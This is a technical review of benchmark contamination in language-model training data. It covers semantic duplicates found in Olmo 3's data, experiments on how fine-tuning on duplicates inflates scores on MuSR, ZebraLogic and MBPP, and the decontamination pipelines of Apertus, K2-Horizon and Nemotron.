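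The rise itself is almost certainly real. Ai2 averaged the scores over three runs, and ZebraLogic scores typically vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.56 points. But the attribution to the leak is weak, for several reasons:

- Reinforcement learning also raised 13 of the model's 19 other scores. On AIME 2024, for example, the score went from 23.5 to 44.3.
- Preference tuning had raised the ZebraLogic score by 10.4 points without any known leak.
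- Olmo 3 Think 7B, which reasons at length before it answers, gained 5.9 points on ZebraLogic from reinforcement learning on a different set of prompts. The auditors didn't search that set, so it could have had a leak of its own.

The model can't have memorised most of the leaked solutions, or it would have scored close to 49.5% or higher. If the leak caused the whole rise, the model solved about 45 more puzzles because of it, or one in eleven of those that leaked. A better test would compare the gains on leaked and unleaked puzzles of the same size. Whatever caused the rise, the 32.9% score includes leaked puzzles, so it doesn't measure performance on unseen puzzles alone.

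### Duplicates of CodeForces and MBPP problems

The auditors found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems (78% in the study's February 2026 version) and for every MBPP problem. Yang and colleagues had flagged only 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, but that dataset has just 20,000 records.

The judge's false matches could account for some of the MBPP result, but not most of it. Even when the auditors counted only the closest matches, 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate, and so few candidates per problem leave few chances for a false match. The corresponding figure for CodeForces was 28% and rose steadily as they included lower-ranked matches, so the 75.9% depends partly on how far they searched.

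They also estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate each MBPP problem, because the judge accepted 40% of the candidates from the most similar 0.1%. At that rate, the 2 million fine-tuning examples would contain about 800 duplicates of an average MBPP problem. Elsewhere they report only tens to one hundred per problem, which may count only the candidates that the judge read. CodeForces problems had far fewer duplicates, with 1,150 confirmed pairs for about 355 problems, or roughly three each.

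For MuSR, the highest similarities were about 0.40. The auditors read the closest matches, found no duplicates, and concluded that the Olmo 3 data contain none. This conclusion is well supported for the post-training data, which they searched completely, but they searched only a 1% sample of the pretraining data, which can easily miss rare texts. If the pretraining data contained 50 copies of a MuSR story, a random 1% sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

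Without the judge, a high threshold on embedding similarity would miss many duplicates and still delete some texts that aren't duplicates. The judge labeled fewer than 1% of the candidates as duplicates below a cosine similarity of about 0.35. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, but even above 0.8 it was only 60 to 85%.

### What published filters would have removed

The auditors reviewed the decontamination methods described in nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every named method compares wording, using exact matching, substrings or n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. Google mentions a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but doesn't explain how it works.

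They then applied published filters to the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of them. All the filters combined removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

These percentages don't show what share of all leaks the filters catch, because Ai2 had already filtered much of the data. Its post-training test suite includes MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, so Ai2 had tried to remove MBPP problems with an 8-gram search. Most of the remaining duplicates were ones that this search can't find. CodeForces isn't in the suite, so Ai2 had no reason to remove its problems, and more of them survived with their wording nearly intact. The CodeForces duplicates can't have directly inflated any score in the suite.

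The review lists Olmo 3's own method as a 13-gram search and cites the description of decon. But Ai2 used the Tülu 3 rule, which matches shorter n-grams, on the post-training data instead of decon.

Small classifiers may do better than word matching. The auditors fine-tuned two open models, each on about 13,000 of Gemini's labels. On held-out pairs, one classifier found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and the other found 89% of the MBPP duplicates. About 97% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates according to Gemini's labels, but the classifiers may have learned Gemini's mistakes as well. A quarter of the test pairs were duplicates, far more than in a real corpus, so a builder would still need to select likely candidates with embeddings first, or false matches could outnumber real ones.

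### When a more general problem is a leak

Whether all these duplicates should count as contamination depends on how contamination is defined. The auditors used a language model to sort 2,350 of the pairs by how the training text differed from the test problem.

| Form of duplication | CodeForces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
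| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the first four rows contain the same problem in other words or another language. They make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. For CodeForces, that is about 312 pairs, which cover at most two thirds of the 468 problems. They probably cover far fewer, since some problems have several duplicates.

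Training data can clearly leak a test problem by containing a more general version of it. One CodeForces test problem asks how many triangular pieces a character called Bessie can cut from a polygon-shaped cake, using corners she has already chosen. The training data contain the hard version, in which the solver may choose some extra corners. Setting the number of extra corners to zero gives the easier one, so a model that has learned to solve the hard version needs no new idea for the test problem.

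In other pairs, the difference matters more. A second CodeForces problem involves counting the pairs of numbers in a list that meet a divisibility condition. The training problem allows more kinds of list, so the judge counted it as more general, but its lists have at most 100,000 numbers, while those in the test problem have up to 500,000. The contest set this problem in two versions that differed only in the length of the list, because a program fast enough for the short lists may be too slow for the long ones.

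One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring. The judge matched it with a training example that is a standard exercise, finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list. The same method solves both, but only after the programmer notices that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1. Noticing this is most of the difficulty, so the training example is closer to useful practice than to a leaked answer.

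Many MBPP matches are elementary programming exercises. One task is to check whether two lists have an element in common, and the matching training example is to list the common elements. Solving the second also solves the first, since one only has to check whether the resulting list is empty. This pair meets the auditors' definition of a duplicate, but a model could hardly learn programming from a corpus without such exercises. Another task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and the formula is in any geometry textbook.

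How much overlap with training data matters therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. An MBPP score can still show whether a model can write basic functions, even if it has practised every one of them, but it is poor evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar tasks. Contest problems are supposed to require a new idea, so a training example that reveals the idea undermines a CodeForces score more. But a shared algorithm isn't always a leak, because much of the skill is recognising which known algorithm fits a new problem.

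A training problem that matches a benchmark problem may also come with an answer that doesn't solve it. The fine-tuning data contain a reworded CodeForces problem about splitting a string into pieces, and the answer given is a program that tries every substring. The longest permitted input has about 20 billion substrings, so the program would run out of time, and a model that learned this answer would fail the test problem.

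The judge in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* makes finer distinctions by grading how severe each case of contamination is. It counts copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and "method leakage" as contamination, but the developers delete a sample only if the contamination is severe. A builder using this kind of rule could remove the hard version of the cake problem and keep the exercise on common list elements.

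## Fine-tuning on duplicates: what happens to benchmark scores

The Tülu 3 team matched about 18% of the questions in the MATH benchmark to data in NuminaMath-TIR. The effect of such an overlap on a model's score depends on what the model learned from the matched questions, and on whether it learned anything that also helps with the rest.

### The inflation formula

The simplest estimate treats the benchmark as a mixture of leaked and clean questions. If c is the leaked share, a is the model's accuracy on clean questions and a′ is its accuracy on leaked ones, then

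observed score = (1 − c) · a + c · a′.

Suppose 18% of benchmark items leaked into the fine-tuning data (c = 0.18), and the model's accuracy is 60% without the leak (a = 0.60) but 90% on leaked items (a′ = 0.90). The score is then (1 − c) · a + c · a′ = 0.492 + 0.162 = 0.654, or 65.4%. The leak inflates the score by c · (a′ − a), here 5.4 percentage points, so even a large leak has little effect if it barely raises accuracy on the leaked items.

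The usual remedy is to drop the leaked questions and score the model on the rest. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice to the GPT-3 report, in which the model's developers used n-grams to sort questions into "clean" and "dirty". Llama 3's developers later used the same approach and estimated that leaks might have added up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common sense.

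This works only if the search finds every leaked question and the leaked questions are no easier than the rest, which was doubtful for phi-1. It also works only if a leak helps the model on the leaked questions alone. Suppose that training on them also adds h to the model's accuracy on held-out questions. The score is then

(1 − c) · (a + h) + c · a′.

With h = 0.10, the model scores 73.6% on the whole benchmark and 70% on the clean questions. Dropping the leaked questions removes 3.6 points of inflation, but the remaining score is still inflated by 10 points.

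A leaked question can help a model answer others in the same benchmark if they are near-duplicates or if its text gives away their answers. Bordt and colleagues found such questions in all the commonly used benchmarks and filtered them out before their own experiments. But a leak could also teach a model how to handle a type of problem, and no filter would prevent that.

### MuSR: no difference between seen and held-out mysteries

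*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, which also audited Olmo 3's data, tested the assumption by experiment. It split a benchmark in half, fine-tuned the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested the model on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark, a different test of a similar ability. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for training, which used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

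MuSR includes the tree of facts behind each murder mystery, so the auditors could use GPT-4 to write new stories with the same solution. Some new stories kept the whole tree, some changed one branch of facts that did not affect the answer, and others changed every branch about the innocent suspect. The control was True Detective, another set of mysteries. In the tables below, a dash means the training data had no duplicates, so every benchmark item was held out.

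| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Held-out half | True Detective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same tree | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| New story, one branch changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| New story, all innocent-suspect branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Most similar fine-tuning texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| Most similar reinforcement-learning texts | – | 65.3 | 26.7 |

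Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half of the mysteries that had leaked and the half that had not. With 125 items in each half, the sampling error is about 3 points, much larger than any difference between the halves. Even removing every leaked mystery from the test would have left a score of about 87%, with no sign of contamination.

Recall of particular mysteries can't explain a gain on mysteries the model had never seen. For a held-out item, duplicates of the other items are practice problems from the same source. The model probably learned how to work through a MuSR story, largely by imitating the solutions. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions instead of Opus, accuracy reached only 81 to 83%. Both sets of models ended up a few points below their teachers, which scored 91.6% (Opus) and 84.0% (GPT-4.1 mini) on MuSR.

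The auditors conclude that training texts affect the score only if they duplicate test items, because fine-tuning on the most similar texts in the Olmo 3 data barely changed it. But even those texts were nothing like MuSR mysteries, which weakens the comparison. A fairer test would be to fine-tune on newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test item, which would probably improve the score on the held-out half as much as the duplicates did.

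The auditors call a gain "shallow generalisation" when it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The flat True Detective scores fit that description, but Olmo 3 started at 28% on a test where guessing gives about 24%, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown in its scores.

### ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates do not help

For ZebraLogic, the auditors paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. The control was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

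| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Held-out half | ARC-Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Shuffled and substituted | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| Shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Most similar fine-tuning texts | – | 22.9 | not tested |

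Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the held-out half. Semantic duplicates added almost nothing, and those with all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The auditors suspect that the changes together made the puzzles and their solutions too different from the test. This may explain the drop, but not why paraphrasing alone, which kept every name and value, added so little.

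The "held-out" half of ZebraLogic was also not entirely new to the model. Olmo 3 Instruct had already trained on about half of the benchmark during reinforcement learning, and that training included many items from both halves. Flat scores on the science quiz show that fine-tuning did no general damage, but the quiz is a poor control for logic puzzles because a real improvement in logical deduction might not raise its scores.

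### MBPP: a rise on HumanEval

Claude Opus 4.5 paraphrased the MBPP tasks and wrote alternative Python solutions that passed the original tests. HumanEval served as the control.

| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Held-out half | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Most similar fine-tuning texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

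Exact duplicates raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the held-out half, much as the simple formula assumes. Semantic duplicates raised scores less on the seen half (8.7 points) but more on the held-out half (7.2). That 7.2-point gain may be partly due to chance, since each of the two scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

The 11.7-point rise on HumanEval is larger and doesn't fit the pattern of shallow generalisation. The prompt for the alternative solutions specified a comment above each line of code and a different approach each time. Such varied, explained examples may teach programming well. If so, part of the held-out gain on MBPP is a real improvement, and subtracting the whole gain as contamination would be a mistake.

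Across the three benchmarks, h ranged from about −8 to +22 points, so no single correction for held-out gains would be right for all of them.

### Four duplicates per 10,000 examples

The training data in those experiments was almost entirely benchmark duplicates. To imitate a real instruction-tuning corpus, the researchers took 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and replaced 500 with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on this mixture, on a version with exact duplicates, and on the clean data. The table shows accuracy after five and ten passes through the data.

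| Model | Passes | Seen: clean | Seen: semantic | Seen: exact | Held-out: clean | Held-out: semantic | Held-out: exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 71.1 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 71.9 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
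| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 55.4 | 70.4 | 99.5 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

After ten passes, semantic duplicates raised held-out accuracy by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points over the clean run, all statistically significant differences. The Qwen models trained on exact duplicates answered nearly every seen item correctly, and their accuracy on the held-out half rose by 6.6 and 11.7 points.

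The result for Olmo 3 is the least certain. After five passes, the contaminated model scored slightly below the clean one on held-out items. More than half of the later gap arose because the clean model fell from 57.4 to 51.0. Measured against the clean model's better checkpoint, the contaminated model is ahead by 5 points. The p-value of 0.037 reflects variation between test items, not between training runs, and the clean model's 6-point drop suggests that runs may vary considerably.

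MuSR mysteries have two suspects, so guessing gives about 50%. All three models started between 50 and 56%, and Olmo 3 was back near that level after ten passes over clean data. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to do the task at all, which would matter less for a model that could already do it.

The auditors found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, and the contamination rate they applied to it was their MBPP estimate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples. That rate may not be realistic for MuSR, since short Python exercises are far more likely to recur than a long mystery with a particular solution. Even for MBPP the rate may be too high, since the study's own counts of duplicates per problem imply a much lower one.

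Applying the rate to 125 mysteries at once also made MuSR problems 5% of the corpus. Someone who added that many on purpose would expect the model to get better at them. The experiment is good evidence that a modest share of benchmark-like data can raise held-out scores, but it doesn't show that accidental leaks usually do.

### Forgetting, when instruction tuning comes last

Benchmark questions leaked early in training can lose their effect on scores. Bordt and colleagues trained small GPT-3-style models on web text into which they had inserted questions from seven benchmarks, each between 4 and 144 times, and kept 10,000 other questions out as a baseline. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount suggested by the Chinchilla rule of thumb. It answered 52% of the held-out questions correctly, 68% of those it had seen 4 times and 95% of those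 it had seen 144 times.

Longer training on fresh text removed the advantage. In another experiment, a model with 124 million parameters was trained on the leaked questions during its second unit of training. After five further units, it did no better on the leaked questions, even those it had seen 144 times, than on the held-out questions. A larger replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), also found much forgetting, but the model kept a statistically significant advantage on the questions repeated 144 times. The paper suggests that these questions may have been easier to begin with.

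Bordt and colleagues also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Its scores on them rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

These results give little reason to expect a model to forget a leak in an instruction-tuning corpus. Forgetting required a long run of new text, and when Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the effect of the contamination levelled off well above zero. Supervised fine-tuning usually makes several passes through one corpus, and comparatively little training follows it. For a 7B model, five Chinchilla units would be 700 billion tokens. Forgetting was also faster with stronger weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at each step, but the auditors' copy of Olmo 3's fine-tuning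 recipe sets weight decay to zero. Bordt and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, but their results suggest searching the data from the last stages of training most carefully.

Instruction tuning can also restore the score advantage from test items seen earlier in training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run, using Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim then fine-tuned both on the benchmarks' official training portions, which contained no test items, and the contaminated models scored higher, in most cases by 2 to 4 points. Reinforcement learning with GRPO had a similar effect.

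Gaps of this size are close to the sampling error. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so two models that both score around 60% can easily differ by 3 points by chance. But most of the gaps were in the same direction, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, it also appeared on HumanEval and GSM-Plus, which Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret as a sign that the models had learned a more general skill from the leaked data. But GSM-Plus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so many of its items are altered copies of leaked ones. The advantage on HumanEval is better evidence for their interpretation.

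Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* that clean fine-tuning could also have the opposite effect. They pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Fine-tuning on MATH's training portion improved predictions of the test solutions in models pretrained with fewer than ten copies, and worsened them in models pretrained with more. The heavily contaminated models seem to have lost more through forgetting than they gained from the fine-tuning. Because the models were very small and the study measured how well they predicted the reference solutions rather than how many problems they solved, the result doesn't directly contradict the one by Kocyigit and Yildirim.

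In the same experiments, the leak helped only on the exact test problems. With enough copies, the models solved nearly all of MATH, but their accuracy fell to practically zero when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Unlike the 13B model that Yang and colleagues trained on rephrased questions, these models had no mathematical ability to build on. Even on the original problems, choosing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, cut some contaminated scores by a factor of 40. The a′ in the inflation formula therefore depends on how the tester runs the model as well as on what the model has memorized.

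### Training on the test task

A model can gain an advantage on a benchmark even if none of the benchmark's questions leak. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for any way developers use knowledge of a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. They regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and distinct from contamination. The IFEval-style prompts in Tülu 3 are an example of training on the test task.

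Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues evaluated 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more from this fine-tuning, and both gaps shrank to half a point.

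Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' advantage on MMLU carried over to other tests in the same format, which shouldn't happen if the models had simply memorised MMLU questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer and older models scored about the same when the test compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 and 11 points respectively. Presenting MMLU without the listed options almost eliminated the newer models' lead on it.

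The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 maths problems teaches arithmetic reasoning as well as the test format, and a model that learned this reasoning from pretraining data has a useful skill. Its advantage disappears when the compared models are fine-tuned equally, but the earlier advantage may have reflected a real difference in ability.

The gains on held-out MuSR questions come from training on the test task, since the model practised on mysteries of the same type. A developer who deliberately added a benchmark's official training set would expect the same kind of gain. When duplicates are accidental, nobody knows the model has practised, so nobody allows for it when comparing scores.

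### Defining contamination by its effect

Because different causes can have the same effect on a score, some researchers define contamination by its effect. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) proposes calling a model contaminated if its benchmark score is higher than its performance on a similar test would predict, whatever the reason. By this definition, a leak that no longer raises the model's score doesn't count. A model can also be contaminated without a leak, for example if someone picked it from thousands of candidates for its benchmark score.

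ConStat works as follows:

1. Choose a reference benchmark and run a set of reference models (20 in the paper) on both tests.
2. Fit a curve, H, that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the original. This corrects for differences in difficulty.
3. Run the suspect model on both tests and compute δ = (actual score) − H(reference score).
4. Repeat the calculation on resampled models and questions to estimate how likely such a δ is by chance.

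In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Given that score, the curve predicts 37% on the original benchmark, but the model scores 72%, so δ, the actual score minus the predicted one, is 35 points.

The reference benchmark determines which kinds of gain δ measures. If it consists of the same questions in new words, a high δ means that the model has memorised the wording. If it consists of new questions in the same style, δ also includes gains from recalling answers to the original questions, however they are phrased. If it is a different benchmark for the same skill, δ also includes gains from practice with the original's type of problem. Dekoninck and colleagues consider this last kind of gain the least serious and the hardest to interpret. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had a δ of 36 points on GSM8K when they used MathQA as the reference, but on MathQA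 the model had to choose an option immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

With new questions as the reference, the estimated δ was 8 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and about 9 for the three top-ranked 7B models on a public leaderboard. These estimates are relative to the reference models, so a leak that helped all of them equally would not show up.

To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned models on half of a benchmark and treated the score gap between the two halves as the true effect. ConStat's estimates closely matched this gap (r² = 0.94). But treating the gap as the true effect relies on the same assumption as scoring only the clean items. For the Olmo 3 models trained on MuSR duplicates, the gap was less than a point, and a reference set of new MuSR mysteries would also have given a δ near zero. Only a different benchmark could have revealed the 20-point gain,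 provided the model could do that benchmark at all.

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose reporting each score with a measure of how far it can be trusted. They had one copy of a model pass a question on to another copy, which had to answer without seeing the original. In the clean condition, the first copy passed on the question as fully as possible. In the noisy condition, between one and nine copies each deleted, rewrote and distorted parts of it. If accuracy was higher in the noisy condition, they took this as a sign that scattered cues had helped the model recall a leaked question.

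With eight noisy copies, 10 of 12 models beat their clean score. With nine, the models corrected 180 wrong answers and changed 116 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of about 5 points over 1,200 answers. But the clean condition used only one copy. Nine rewritings of a question may restore details that a single one loses, and some may hint at an answer worked out during the rewriting. With one noisy copy, accuracy fell by about 3 points, as expected without a leak. The test used only 100 questions. Drawing much of a conclusion about contamination from this method would require a comparison with nine clean copies or with newly written questions.

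### Comparing two models

A leak matters most when it affects only one of the two models being compared. If that is the weaker model, it scores higher than the stronger one whenever c · (a′ − a) exceeds the real difference between them.

Suppose instead that both models trained on the same leaked 18% of the questions and answer 90% of those correctly. If they solve 60% and 64% of the remaining questions, they score 65.4% and 68.7% overall. The stronger model still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.3. Two models fine-tuned on the same public corpus may therefore be easier to compare with each other than with a model trained on different data, although they could still differ in how much of the leaked material they remember.

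Tests on new material can separate the possible causes of a high score, at least roughly:

| What the model learned | Leaked items | New items in the same style | Related benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particular answers | higher | no change | no change |
| How to handle this type of problem | higher | higher | little change |
| A broader skill | higher | higher | higher |

A fresh test set written in the same way as the old one detects recalled answers. If one model's score drops much more than those of models with similar ability, a leak is a likely reason. If all their scores drop, the new questions may only be harder. Benchmarks that keep adding questions, such as LiveCodeBench, allow this comparison to be repeated. However, fresh questions don't detect training on similar ones, because a model trained on hundreds of MuSR-style mysteries will do well on new ones too.

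Detecting that kind of practice requires a control benchmark. The Olmo 3 auditors recommend reporting a control from the same field with every score, and choosing one on which the model scores well above chance. Developers with access to the weights can instead give all the models the same practice before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. This evens out familiarity with the task, but a model that has memorised particular answers may keep that advantage.

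A control benchmark can also be contaminated. HumanEval is a natural control for MBPP, but it is also among the benchmarks that appear most often in public programming data, and both consist of short Python exercises that can easily resemble one another. If duplicates of MBPP tasks include close matches to HumanEval problems, both scores will rise, and a gain from leaked problems will look like a general improvement in programming.

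## Three decontamination pipelines: Apertus, K2-Horizon and Nemotron 3.5

No one can reliably calculate what a benchmark score would have been without a leak, so developers try to delete benchmark questions before training. Three open-model projects have described in detail how they did this. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used a filter that adds up the wording shared with benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a much larger word-matching search. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA combined word matching with embeddings and an LLM judge.

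### Apertus: adding up the shorter overlaps

Apertus is a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its developers assembled roughly four million fine-tuning examples, largely from public datasets, and searched them for the benchmarks they used during development and for the final evaluation. The search has four steps:

1. Find every training prompt that shares an 8-gram with a benchmark prompt.
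2. Align the two texts with the Ratcliff-Obershelp algorithm, which finds the longest run of tokens they share, then the longest shared run on each side of it, and so on.
3. Ignore shared runs of fewer than five tokens.
4. Remove the training sample if the remaining runs add up to more than half the length of the benchmark prompt.

The Tülu 3 search counts only tokens in shared runs of eight or more. The Apertus filter needs one such run to start the alignment, but then also counts runs of five, six and seven tokens. Suppose a dataset contains a 20-token test question with the tokens at positions 5 and 14 changed, which leaves unchanged runs of 4, 8 and 6 tokens. The Tülu 3 search counts only the 8-token run, so coverage is 40% and the sample stays. The Apertus filter also counts the 6-token run, which raises coverage to 70%, so it removes the sample.

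Of the 190 ways to change two tokens in a 20-token question, 64 go undetected by the Tülu 3 rule and only 13 by the Apertus filter. In ten of those 13, such as changing tokens 8 and 16, no 8-gram is left unchanged, so the program never aligns the texts.

### Translated problems

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this filter found hundreds of translated benchmark problems. In their published example, the training data contain a maths problem in English, and the benchmark contains the same problem with the instruction in Urdu. Both ask the reader to simplify

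4 / (√108 + 2√12 + 2√27).

The code that typesets the fraction is a long string of commands, brackets and numbers, which the translator left unchanged. This shared string makes up 62% of the benchmark prompt, which is enough for removal.

The filter therefore catches translations only when much of the problem is in notation that all languages share. The baker's question in German has little in common with the English version except the number 12, so the two share no 8-gram and the filter keeps the German copy. It can also miss a maths problem if the formula is short, or if the translated instruction is so long that the formula makes up less than half of the prompt's tokens. NVIDIA found Chinese translations of MATH-500 problems in its training data. Some also asked for a new quantity, such as the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. These versions shared almost no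 n-grams with the benchmark.

A builder who plans to translate a dataset can avoid the difficulty by searching it for benchmark text first. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (*MultiSynt/MT*, 2026) translated 155 million English web documents into 36 languages for pretraining, and searched the English originals for runs of 8 to 13 tokens from benchmarks. They flagged 34,969 documents, about 0.02%. Searching the originals once covers every target language, but it can't help with datasets that other people have already translated.

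They then trained a small model on the English documents with and without the flagged ones, and found no measurable difference on five benchmarks. Partly for that reason, they released the translated corpus without removing anything. But the experiment had little chance of finding a difference, because about two thirds of the flagged documents matched BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, which was not among the five benchmarks. Of the five, only HellaSwag had many matches (3,034 documents), while PIQA had two and OpenBookQA had one.

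### Apertus scores with and without decontamination

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also measured how decontamination affected benchmark scores. They fine-tuned a partly trained 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on the Tülu 3 mix, once as released and once after applying their filter. In a third run, they also removed data whose licences were too restrictive. The table shows six of the 13 benchmark scores, as percentages.

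| Benchmark | Tülu 3 mix | Decontaminated | Decontaminated and licence-filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 66.5 | 64.2 | 59.8 |
| HumanEval (ten attempts) | 36.5 | 35.3 | 38.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 48.2 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| GSM8K | 48.2 | 47.9 | 50.1 |
| MMLU (strict scoring) | 51.3 | 51.3 | 25.3 |
| IFEval | 53.6 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| Mean of all 13 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 43.5 |

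The mean of the 13 printed scores fell by 0.4 points after decontamination. The paper's text gives the averages before and after as 44.2 and 44.3, but those are the scores on a single benchmark, BBQ. Nine scores fell, three rose and one stayed the same, and most of the changes are small enough to be noise. Licence filtering lowered the mean by about 3 more points, mainly because the MMLU score collapsed.

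This is weak evidence about the effect of leaks, because Ai2 had already cleaned the Tülu 3 mix against many of the same benchmarks. The experiment measured the effect of a second cleaning with a somewhat stricter rule and a different list of benchmarks. The second cleaning did little harm to the model.

### K2-Horizon: 208 benchmarks and 88,625 documents

The K2-Horizon developers searched trillions of tokens of training data, most of it for pretraining. They used Ai2's decon tool with some changes:

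1. Split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage.
2. Store hashes of the items' n-grams in an index that shows which item each came from. For questions, the developers used 8-grams instead of the tool's default 5-grams, so that a match needs a longer overlap.
3. Look for these n-grams in each training document and extend any match token by token.
4. Score the overlap from 0 to 1. The formula gives extra weight to rare n-grams, and the shorter the benchmark item, the closer the match has to be.
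5. Remove the whole document if the score is at least 0.85.

They ran this search for all 208 benchmarks in their registry. After looking at the results, they deleted matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report scores (27 registry entries). For ARC and GSM8K, they ignored matches with the training splits.

The search found 197,149 matches between a document and a benchmark item, and removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. These totals exclude two collections that the developers had not finished cleaning, which had another 12,616 matches in 8,462 documents. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, account for about 85% of the 197,149 matches. Most matches were nearly exact, with 172,000 scoring 0.95 or higher.

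Instruction data, which the developers used here as pretraining text, were among the main sources of leaks. The highest contamination rate, 0.026% of documents, was in what they call SFT reasoning data. This collection has 8.6 million answers to prompts with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, and 32.2 million conversations turned into plain text. The developers wrote the prompts for the first part from their own templates, so most of the leaks probably came from the conversations. Public instruction-style datasets, two web datasets and a set of model-written texts about data science together supplied about two thirds of the removed documents.

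Splitting items into questions and answers has a drawback for instruction data, because a document scores lower if it contains the question without the benchmark's answer. This protects web pages that resemble a test question by chance from removal, but public instruction datasets often pair an old question with a new answer. Some of those records could score below 0.85 even if they contain the question verbatim.

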